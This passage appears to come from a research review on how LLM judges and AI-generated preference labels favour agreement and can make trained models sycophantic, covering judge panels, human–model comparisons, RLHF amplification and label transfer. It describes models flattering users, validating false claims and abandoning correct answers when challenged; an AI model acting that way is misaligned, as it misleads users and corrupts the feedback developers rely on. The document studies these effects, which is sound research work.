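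Now suppose they vote in turn. Each judge sees the earlier votes, gives each the same weight as its own opinion, and follows its own opinion in a tie. If the first two judges agree, the third will join them even if it disagrees, because two votes outweigh one. Every later judge will do the same. The panel's majority is now right 84% of the time.

The larger problem is that agreement is no longer strong evidence that a label is correct. All nine judges will be wrong whenever the first two are both wrong, which happens 9% of the time. With separate votes, all nine would be wrong about once in 50,000 cases. The sequential panel would badly mislead a developer who keeps only unanimous labels on the assumption that they are the safest.

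The judges in this example are being sensible, since each treats the others as equally reliable. People can also conform when they have less reason to. *CoBRA* (2025), which adapts classic social-science experiments to language-model agents, cites Asch's experiment, in which participants judging the length of lines were likely to go along with a group's clearly incorrect answers.

Debate lets judges exchange reasons as well as votes, so it could correct mistakes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate also reduces bias. One model scored two answers and explained its scores. A second model, whose instructions encouraged it to disagree, criticised the judgment and offered its own. The first model could then revise its scores, and the exchange continued for three rounds. The researchers ran each debate with and without a line, visible to both models,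 reporting that most people favoured one answer.

In all 18 combinations of nine model pairings and two datasets, the reported majority changed more verdicts after one round of debate than before the debate. The share of verdicts it left unchanged fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points. After three rounds, that share was still below its starting level in 16 of the 18 combinations.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying the bias, but debate may instead make verdicts less stable. Two runs of the same debate can reach different verdicts even if nobody mentions a majority, especially when one participant has been encouraged to disagree, and this would lower the same measure. General instability would also explain why the first round lowered the measure for the other three changes they tested, including an instruction to reason before judging. Comparing two runs of each debate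 without the line about the majority would show how much of the drop to attribute to that line.

As an alternative, they tested a separate final judge. Several models judged the answers without seeing one another's work, and the final judge either selected one of their judgments or wrote its own after reading them all. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after the majority line was added, with all four models supplying judgments. The first number in each cell is for MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and the second is for CALM's data.

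| Final judge | Judging alone | Selecting a judgment | Writing its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74.6 / 74.0 | 74.0 / 71.5 | 77.7 / 75.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.3 / 76.8 | 75.8 / 75.4 | 73.1 / 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 63.8 | 73.3 / 69.2 |

Selecting a judgment was slightly worse than judging alone in every case. Writing a new one helped GPT-4o mini, hurt Llama and made little difference to DeepSeek. A final judge mostly avoids the drop that comes with debate, but it does not reliably reduce the majority's influence.

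Larger pools of judges gave steadier verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, probably because judges favour different positions and their errors partly cancel. A line reporting that a majority prefers one answer pushes all the judges toward that answer. In the CALM rerun, some judges leaned toward the first answer and others toward the second, but the majority line produced no net shift away from the backed answer in any of the 15 judges.

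Voting separately therefore keeps judges from copying one another, but it cannot make their errors independent if they all read the same misleading cue. Lukassen and colleagues found that cues reversed the verdicts of typed models and of the 2026 language-model judges on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. The 90% accuracy in the nine-judge example is thus a best case. A real panel with such similar weaknesses may perform little better than one of its members on the prompts where a cue is most misleading.

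## Whether model judges favour agreement more than people do

A model judge that favours agreement may still be no worse than the crowdworkers it replaced. To show that judges amplify people's preference for agreement, researchers have to give people and judges the same pairs of answers and find that the judges pick the agreeing answer more often. Equal rates would mean that the judges reproduce that preference, and a lower rate among judges would mean that they weaken it.

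*DSArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data, compares people's preferences with those of model judges on speed rather than agreement. On the same 500 pairs of analyses, people chose the faster one 37.4% of the time, and three model judges chose it 31.1% of the time on average. Both groups preferred the slower analysis, but the judges' preference was stronger by about six percentage points. If people and judges had seen different pairs, differences between the pairs could easily have caused a gap that small.

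The way researchers count votes also affects the comparison. Suppose every annotator has a 60% chance of picking the agreeing answer in any pair. The majority of three such annotators will pick it 65% of the time. A model judge with the same 60:40 preference will pick it every time if its hard label always records the likelier choice. Soft labels, which record the judge's probabilities, would keep the 60:40 split.

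### The same pairs for people and judges

In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how much people and model judges favour agreement, using the 100 opinionated questions and the double rewriting described earlier. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. Its instructions for the agreeable version suggested validating the user's perspective and mirroring the user's language, without going "over the top". People and model judges compared that version with the one from which GPT-4o had removed the agreeable language.

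The human judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three of them read each pair, chose a version or called a tie, and wrote a short reason. The prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could also call a tie. They chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while the human majority chose it about 50%. Four reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, chose it slightly less often than people did.

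Strictly speaking, the prompted judges had no human lean to amplify on these pairs. They added one.

The sample has only 85 pairs, because the researchers dropped 15 on which the human votes produced a tie or a three-way split. With that many pairs, a gap between 50% and 75% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the result, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the measured one.

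The human votes are also less informative than they seem, because the three participants were unanimous about as often as chance would predict. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 74.1%, which counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds. That implies the participants were unanimous on only about 22% of the pairs. Three people voting at random would be unanimous 25% of the time, or about 21% if one vote in ten was a tie.

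People had no shared preference on most pairs, so the 50% probably doesn't mean they thought agreement improved half the answers and spoiled the other half. Random votes from careless participants would produce the same pattern and hide a real preference for or against agreement. But participants recruited on the same terms were unanimous on about 42% of pairs when one answer had more structure, such as a list, than the other, so they could evidently agree when they cared about the difference.

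The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, which Bharadwaj and colleagues treat as substantial miscalibration. But because the majority's choices were nearly random, even a perfect model of human taste would disagree with them nearly half the time. The share of agreeable answers chosen is the more useful figure here.

### What the gap might measure

The rewritten answers combine agreement with praise and warmth, so a judge could choose them for their friendly tone rather than their agreement. Given two equally friendly answers, the same judge might prefer the one that defends modern art to the one that calls it lazy. The questions are also about matters of opinion, so the result gives little evidence about whether judges accept false claims more readily than people do.

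A smaller problem is that GPT-4o both wrote the answers and was one of the judges, and models can favour their own writing. Because it wrote both versions, that preference would matter only if the agreeable version was closer to its usual style.

The three prompted judges are also old, and the direction of a bias can change between generations. In the 2026 rerun of CALM, newer judges mostly resisted reported majorities and marked down invented citations. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares somewhat newer judges with people on features other than agreement. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured answers that fulfilled harmful or inappropriate requests less than people did, by about six points. GPT-5.1 also strongly disfavoured replies that pointed to external resources, while Reddit users rated such replies highly. These results show that a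 judge can be stricter than people about giving users what they want.

The most serious doubt about the comparison concerns the human participants, who were reading a stranger's opinion. Someone who likes modern art has no reason to enjoy an answer that agrees it is lazy, and about as many participants may have disliked a given opinion as shared it. But much preference data comes from people judging answers to their own messages, and they might well pick the agreeing answer more than half the time.

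### The lean in human preference data

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the lean towards agreement in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers chose answers in the role of the user. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries each chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

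They used Gemini 3 Flash to find the claims in each user's messages, decide whether each claim was valid, and rate how far each answer agreed with it, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out pairs with equal ratings.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Margin (points) | More agreeable answer's share of unequal pairs (%) |
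|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | 59 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | 59 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | 52 |

People in or near the user's role seem to lean toward agreement, which fits the modest effect Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. Their 59% is still well below the 75% to 85% for prompted judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment.

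But the two sets of figures come from different kinds of pairs. The answers in a rewritten pair differ in little besides agreeable language, while two ordinary answers also differ in accuracy, length and detail, which often decide the choice. A judge that picks the agreeable rewrite 80% of the time might pick the more agreeable answer in only 60% of the HH-RLHF pairs. These figures alone can't show whether that happens, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues used models to rate the answers and did not ask them which was better.

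The ratings are noisy. When two other models repeated the grading, they matched Gemini 3 Flash on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were equally agreeable, only 54% and 61% of the time. Random mistakes pull the margins toward zero, so the human lean may be stronger than the table shows. All three graders still found a positive margin in every dataset.

### When people reward the wrong kind of agreement

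Much of this preference for agreement is harmless because users are often right. When the user's claim was factual and valid, the more agreeable answer had a margin of 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted inappropriate agreement separately. Preferred answers contained it slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They argue that such small differences weaken the simple theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter users.

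The margins are small partly because people rarely faced the choice. In 80% to 87% of the pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the inappropriately agreeing answer 58% of the time and Chatbot Arena users chose it 55% of the time, close to the 59% for agreement in general. Only the Community Alignment annotators were neutral, at 50%. People may have chosen these answers for other reasons, such as clearer writing, but they did not reliably mark them down for endorsing something the answers should have challenged.

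Human raters were quicker to penalise inappropriate pushback than inappropriate agreement. When exactly one answer pushed back inappropriately, for example by challenging a valid claim, Chatbot Arena users chose that answer only 26% of the time, and the HH-RLHF crowdworkers 41%. Disliking a wrong correction is sensible, but when raters also tolerate wrong agreement, agreeing becomes the safer choice for a model that is uncertain whether the user is right.

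The preference for agreement also varies with the topic and the user. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a bad justification for how the user treated a friend, the more agreeable answer had a margin of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure may be imprecise, because the researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and 100 comparisons would give a margin of error of about 14 points. But we would expect this result if people find it hard to vote against an answer that takes their side in a personal matter.

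When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but sounded open to disagreement, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Resistance to agreeable answers also varied within Community Alignment, where American annotators preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, although that figure rests on only about 125 choices.

### Validation in advice

People often ask chatbots for advice, and an answer can please the user without endorsing any particular claim. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, used GPT-4o to detect three such habits: validating the user's emotions, giving indirect advice (suggestions instead of clear guidance), and accepting the user's framing of the problem. They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 personal questions from three datasets. Emotional validation appeared in 38% of the preferred answers and 33%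 of the rejected ones, and indirect advice in 58% and 54%. Acceptance of the user's framing did not differ significantly between the two groups.

These differences mostly reflect human choices. PRISM, which *Feedback Forensics* (2025) lists among human feedback datasets, supplied 946 of the questions. Another 359 came from LMSys, the group behind Chatbot Arena, and their labels are probably users' votes. A further 99 came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. The origin of the other 41 is unclear. GPT-4's labels are about 7% of the total, too few to account for much of the result. Cheng and colleagues give no separate figures for them, so their results don't allow even a rough comparison between GPT-4 and people.

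Cheng and colleagues examined 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers made all the choices. Validation appeared in 5% of preferred answers and 4% of rejected ones, and indirectness in 47% and 41%. Acceptance of the user's framing appeared in 55% of both, but only because opposite differences in the dataset's two halves cancelled out. In the helpfulness half, 79% of preferred answers accepted the framing, against 60% of rejected ones. In the harmlessness half, where a good answer is often a refusal, the figures were 31% and 49%.

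The 19-point gap in the helpfulness half may not reflect a strong preference for agreement, because the scorer counted every answer as accepting the framing unless it challenged the question's premise. Most requests for a recipe or a cover letter have no premise worth challenging, so an answer that challenges one is unhelpful.

### Judging under written principles

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not mention agreement in their instructions to the judges. A developer can include instructions against it, like those in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Gaebler and colleagues tested whether such instructions stop judges from favouring agreement by having three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, rank answers with the full constitution in the prompt.

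For the sycophancy task, each model worked with 100 poems and mathematical solutions. The user said they liked the text in one version of the request and disliked it in another. The model wrote five candidate reviews for each version, one for each rating from 1 to 5. It then ranked them by repeatedly picking the remaining review that best fitted the constitution.

The researchers then asked which qualities explained the rankings. They scored each answer on 89 rubric items and fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to rankings. If $S$ is the set of answers still available, the probability that the model picks answer $y$ next is

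$$P(y \mid x, S) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot \phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{\beta \cdot \phi(x,y')}}$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of rubric scores and $\beta$ is the list of fitted weights. If the weight on an item were 0.5, one extra point on that item would multiply an answer's odds of being preferred to an otherwise identical answer by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

One of the items was sycophancy. The scoring model deleted the signs of the user's opinion, obtained a fresh review, and judged whether the original assessment had been altered to suit the user. Praise alone did not raise the sycophancy score, because a good poem deserves praise. This test is close to the definition of agreement bias used here, but applied to the answer instead of the judge.

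The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. After adjusting for the other 88 items, Gemma ranked sycophantic reviews higher, even though the constitution in its prompt discouraged them, while GPT-OSS ranked them lower, in line with the constitution.

The sign of a single weight is weak evidence. The rubric has separate items for feedback that is too soft and feedback that is too harsh, and a review that flatters the user's poem is likely to score high on both softness and sycophancy. When items overlap like this, the fit can split the weight between them in ways that have little to do with what the model favoured. Only about a quarter of the 800 rankings behind each set of weights concerned feedback on writing. Each model also scored its own candidates, so part of the difference between Gemma and GPT-OSS could come from how well each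 detected sycophancy.

The experiment can't show that model judges favour agreement more than people do, because no people ranked the same reviews. It does suggest that a written principle doesn't determine how a judge treats agreement, since three models given the same text apparently treated it in three different ways. A short instruction about favouring agreement might work better than the constitution, which is long and covers much else. Written criteria can also encourage agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when a model turned values such as supportiveness into rubrics that rewarded validating the user.

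### Amplification, reproduction or a property of the judge

The evidence that model judges favour agreement more than people do comes from the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which prompted judges saw the same pairs as people and chose the agreeable version 25 to 35 points more often. A plausible reason is that models learn to give validating answers themselves and so rate such answers higher. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models offered emotional validation in 72% of their answers to advice questions, whereas people did so in 22%.

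Judges may reproduce a human lean toward agreement, but that does not explain why three prompted judges chose the agreeable version so much more often than four reward models did on the same pairs. The reward models' choices do fit this explanation, since they had learned from existing preference data and chose agreeable answers about as often as people did. The participants may also have been the wrong people to compare judges with, because the users and crowdworkers who supply preference data lean toward agreement too, and in Chatbot Arena they seem to lean heavily when the question is whether they behaved well.

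The evidence fits better with the view that whether a model favours agreement more than people do depends on the judge. Reward models and prompted judges gave different results on the same pairs, as did Gemma and GPT-OSS under the same principles. In JudgeBiasBench, agreeable wording reversed 8% of one judge's correct verdicts and 50% of another's. On this view, the three prompted judges of 2025 probably did favour agreeable wording more than people do, at least compared with outside readers, but their results don't predict what a 2026 judge will do.

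A developer would then have to test the judge it plans to use against the people it plans to replace, on pairs that both have labelled. The 85 pairs in the 2025 experiment were enough to detect a gap of 25 points. About 1,600 pairs would be needed to reliably detect a gap of 5 points, which could still matter once training enlarges it.

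## What biased labels do to the trained model

A bias in the labels affects the new model through its reward, and the size of the effect depends on how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to the training objective described earlier:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

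Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, and $Z_\beta(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Lee and colleagues used $\beta$ for a different but related quantity, the penalty weight, and their weight of 0.05 corresponds to a strength of 19.

### A worked example

Suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's false claim half the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all agreeing answers get the same score, that all corrections get another, and that the reward model fits the labels perfectly. If labellers pick the agreeing answer with probability $q$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ points. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

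$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta}$$

The table shows how often the trained model agrees.

| Labellers pick the agreeing answer (%) | Model agrees, β = 1 (%) | Model agrees, β = 3 (%) | Model agrees, β = 19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 35 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 55 | 65 | 98 |
| 60 | 60 | 77 | over 99.9 |
| 80 | 80 | 98 | over 99.9 |

This model copies the labellers' preference exactly at a strength of 1 and exaggerates it at any higher strength. A judge that prefers corrections to agreement slightly too often could therefore produce a model that contradicts its users far too often.

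The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false claim. If it agrees only 1% of the time, labels that favour agreement 55% of the time raise that to 1.8% at an optimisation strength of 3. The increase is small because training reweights answers that the model already gives, and this model almost never agrees. Stronger optimisation weakens this protection, and at a strength of 19 the same labels would raise agreement from 1% to 31%.

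### When labeller bias makes the reward favour agreement

Real answers vary in quality, so a reward model gives agreeing answers many different scores. One might expect the reward to favour agreement whenever labellers pick the agreeing answer more than half the time, but Shapira and colleagues prove that this is not enough. What matters is the average of the labellers' log-odds:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

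The average runs over pairs of answers drawn from the starting policy, where $y_1$ agrees with the user's false claim and $y_0$ corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labellers' preferences exactly, $B$ equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. The reward is then higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when $B$ is positive.

For example, suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Labellers pick the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the first nine and −4.60 for the tenth, which average −0.09, so agreeing answers get a lower reward on average than corrections.

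That average determines the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak. In this example, agreement falls slightly at first, but once the strength passes about 0.1, the trained model agrees more often than the starting model did. It agrees 57% of the time at a strength of 1 and 75% at a strength of 3. Training soon makes the terrible answers very rare, so their low scores no longer reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which agreeing answers score higher on average, but a few corrections with extremely high scores eventually make agreement fall. A developer who compared only average scores would predict the wrong direction in both cases.

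If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labels imperfectly, $B$ has to exceed a margin that grows with the error to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by one percentage point on average, a $B$ above 0.11 is enough. A $B$ of 0.11 is a small bias, equivalent to labellers choosing the agreeing answer about 53% of the time in every pair.

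Shapira and colleagues write about human labellers, but their proof applies to any labeller. They suggest that their analysis supports feedback from rules or models, which could avoid human biases. But a model judge reduces the problem only if its own $B$ is lower than that of human labellers. There is little reason to assume that it is, since the three prompted judges picked agreeable rewrites at least 75% of the time.

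### How often public reward models favour agreement

To find out how common the condition is, Shapira and colleagues modified factual questions so that the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

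The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones. The researchers chose models trained on human comparisons, so these figures reflect human feedback, not AI feedback.

The figures also overstate agreement bias to some extent. The instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and a reward model may simply like the more encouraging style. It may also not know the right answer, and the experiment would need the same answers scored without the user's suggestion to separate such mistakes from bias. (One of the prompts even asks for the assistant's favourite colour, with the user guessing blue.)

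The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. They had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This result is partly built into the method, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, but it confirms that scores measured on one model's answers also apply to another's.

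The reward favoured corrections on most of the prompts, so the 30% to 40% figure cannot show whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall. In this experiment, a model did agree with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before.

### Training against a judge that rewards agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested directly whether a rubric for an admirable quality, such as supportiveness, can lead an AI judge to reward agreement, and whether a model trained on that judge's feedback becomes more sycophantic.

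The researchers deliberately chose qualities that were likely to produce an effect. They started with 3,602 values from a catalogue based on real conversations with AI and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how likely each was to encourage sycophancy. For each of the 200 strongest candidates that also came up often in conversations, the model read 20 pairs of answers and predicted which one a judge devoted to that value would prefer. It predicted the sycophantic answer at least 55% of the time for every candidate. The researchers picked 20 values from the top of the list, where the figure was 85% or more.

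Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value suppressed it by rewarding its opposite, often factual accuracy or a willingness to correct the user.

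The model in training was Llama 3.2 3B, and the live judge was GPT-OSS-120B. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and the judge scored each from 1 to 5. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division can magnify a slight preference. If seven answers score 4 and an agreeable one scores 5, the agreeable answer gets the same normalised score as it would if the others had scored 1.

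After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested the models on about 3,300 messages in which users made claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify.

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20 runs) | 39.88 |
| Neutral | 37.89 |
| Value suppressed (average of 20 runs) | 36.93 |

The gap between emphasised and suppressed rubrics was 2.95 percentage points. It was positive for all 20 values, which would happen by chance about once in a million times if positive and negative gaps were equally likely. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at nearly 6 points. Emphasising a value added only 2 points compared with the neutral judge, a small effect given that the rubrics sometimes explicitly required agreement.

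The training may have been too short to show the full effect. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. At 16 prompts a step, training had covered only about half of the 30,823 prompts. Many ordinary prompts also contain no false claim, so a rubric that rewards agreeing with false claims has no effect on those prompts.

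When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as intellectual objectivity or realistic expectations, reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can make a model more agreeable, but not that rubrics usually do. Because it compares rubrics only with one another, it doesn't show whether the neutral judge made the model more agreeable than it was before training. The rubrics also specified what the judge should reward, so the results provide little evidence about judges that are biased without such instructions.

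### Sycophancy before preference training

All of this assumes that models pick up much of their sycophancy in preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. Before preference training, most models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. The researchers tested versions saved after each stage for three open models with between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3).

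They used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user disputes it. The opinion test measures how often a model sides with the user's stated view, with 50% being neutral. ELEPHANT, the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, measures emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | Change in the last step (points) |
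|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
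| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was only +0.3 points. Fine-tuning added much more, 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT.

Some scores were already too high to rise much. SmolLM3 sided with the user on 92% of opinions before its preference training. An average can also hide opposite changes. On SycEval, preference training made OLMo 3 abandon correct answers more often in mathematics (from 46.9% to 53.5%) but less often in medicine (from 86.7% to 82.2%).

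Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar averages, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the highest-scoring datasets all came from fine-tuning. This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of school mathematics problems about invented people, so the direction probably responds to something other than sycophancy there, such as a friendly tone or named people. Pushing OLMo 3's activity along the direction also raised its sycophancy score by less than 1 point out of 100.

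### Who labelled the preference data

The test scores are relevant to AI feedback because, as far as the published recipes show, models or fixed rules supplied nearly all the labels in these three preference sets.

A model judge labelled the preference data for Tülu 3. The developers compared several judges on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that models trained on the judges' labels performed similarly. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), they chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored answers from several models for about 271,000 prompts, and that the developers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. The scoring cost about $10,000.

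The same paper proposes a cheaper method that needs no judge. A larger and a smaller model both answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer automatically becomes the preferred one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 used both methods. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of its pairs. Another 125,000 paired an answer from Qwen3-32B with a worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and 10,000 came from longer conversations. SmolLM3 reused the Tülu 3 data, along with a version whose name indicates that the same two Qwen models wrote the answers.

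Tülu 3 therefore comes closest to testing a model judge in a real training pipeline. Training on GPT-4o's labels made the model 7.2 points more likely to side with users' opinions but 5.8 points less likely to abandon a correct answer, and barely changed its score on ELEPHANT. These mixed results don't show that AI labels make models more sycophantic overall. They also don't show whether human labels would have been better or worse, because nobody trained the same model on human labels for the same pairs.

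### How labels can pass on sycophancy that nobody rewarded

By contrast, Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers more often after preference training. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

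The conflict with Yang and colleagues probably comes from the tests, and both results can be true of the same model. SycEval also supports its challenges with invented arguments and citations, which misled the fine-tuned model 60% of the time even before preference training. Blank and colleagues used short challenges without evidence, which the fine-tuned model mostly resisted, so preference training had more room to make it worse.

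To find the cause, Blank and colleagues repeated the preference training on each half of the data separately. The judge-free pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 also raised it, but by less than half as much as the full dataset did. When they swapped the labels on the judge-free pairs, making the tiny model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and the two models writing the answers were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference.

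Yet the data contained almost no sycophancy to imitate. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both answers complied with a reasonable request.

The explanation lies in who wrote the answers. If model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the Bradley–Terry reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

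This reward is high for anything $C$ is more likely to write than $R$. Training therefore moves the new model towards $C$'s habits and away from $R$'s, including habits that can't be seen in any single pair of responses. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

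A model judge can make the trained model more sycophantic without favouring agreement itself. The larger models in the study tended to be both more capable and more sycophantic. A judge that picks the better answer will often pick one from a larger model, and the trained model may learn the larger model's habit of giving in. Blank and colleagues suggest that this is why GPT-4.1's labels raised the rate of sycophancy. It would also explain why they raised it less than the judge-free labels did, since GPT-4.1 chose among answers from 23 models and did not always prefer the most sycophantic model's answer.

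Results from Tülu 3 support this account. With the original labels from GPT-4o, preference training slightly reduced how often the model gave in. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with judge-free pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. The developers did not record which model wrote each original answer, so nobody can check whether GPT-4o favoured less sycophantic models.

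A developer who tests only the judge, using pairs that differ in a single cue, would miss this route because it depends on which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers and how sycophantic those models are.

### Fine-tuning on answers written by models

If models are already sycophantic after fine-tuning, the answers they learned to imitate may be the cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading models wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had already gone through preference training. A bias in the labels used to train an older model could therefore reach a new model through the older model's answers, before the new model's developers have collected any labels of their own.

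Some evidence suggests that models can learn to give in to challenges through imitation. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on the preferred answers alone, it gave in more often than before, but the increase was less than half of what preference training caused. Fine-tuning thus has a weaker effect for a given set of answers, but developers use far more fine-tuning data. Counting examples, as Yang and colleagues do, exaggerates fine-tuning's contribution because each pair has a larger effect in preference training.

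Labels on older models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Before any fine-tuning, the three models sided with users' opinions about 72% of the time. These early versions only continue text, and agreement may be the natural continuation after someone describes their beliefs at length. Their training text may also include chatbot conversations copied from the web, so the 72% figure doesn't isolate what a model would learn from human writing.

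As a first check on the influence of human preferences, Yang and colleagues measured replies written and voted on by Reddit users. The preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones along the sycophancy direction, but the gap was only a quarter to a half as large as in the three models' own preference data. Model-made labels may favour sycophancy more than people's votes do, but the smaller gap could equally reflect differences between replies written by people and by models. The comparison also provides no evidence about the private data used to train the models that wrote the fine-tuning answers.

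In a cleaner test, researchers would fine-tune one base model twice on the same requests, once with answers written by people and once with answers from a preference-trained model. If the second version agreed with users' errors more often, the labels used to train the preference-trained model would be a plausible cause. To confirm this, the researchers would need a third run with answers from that same model before its preference training.

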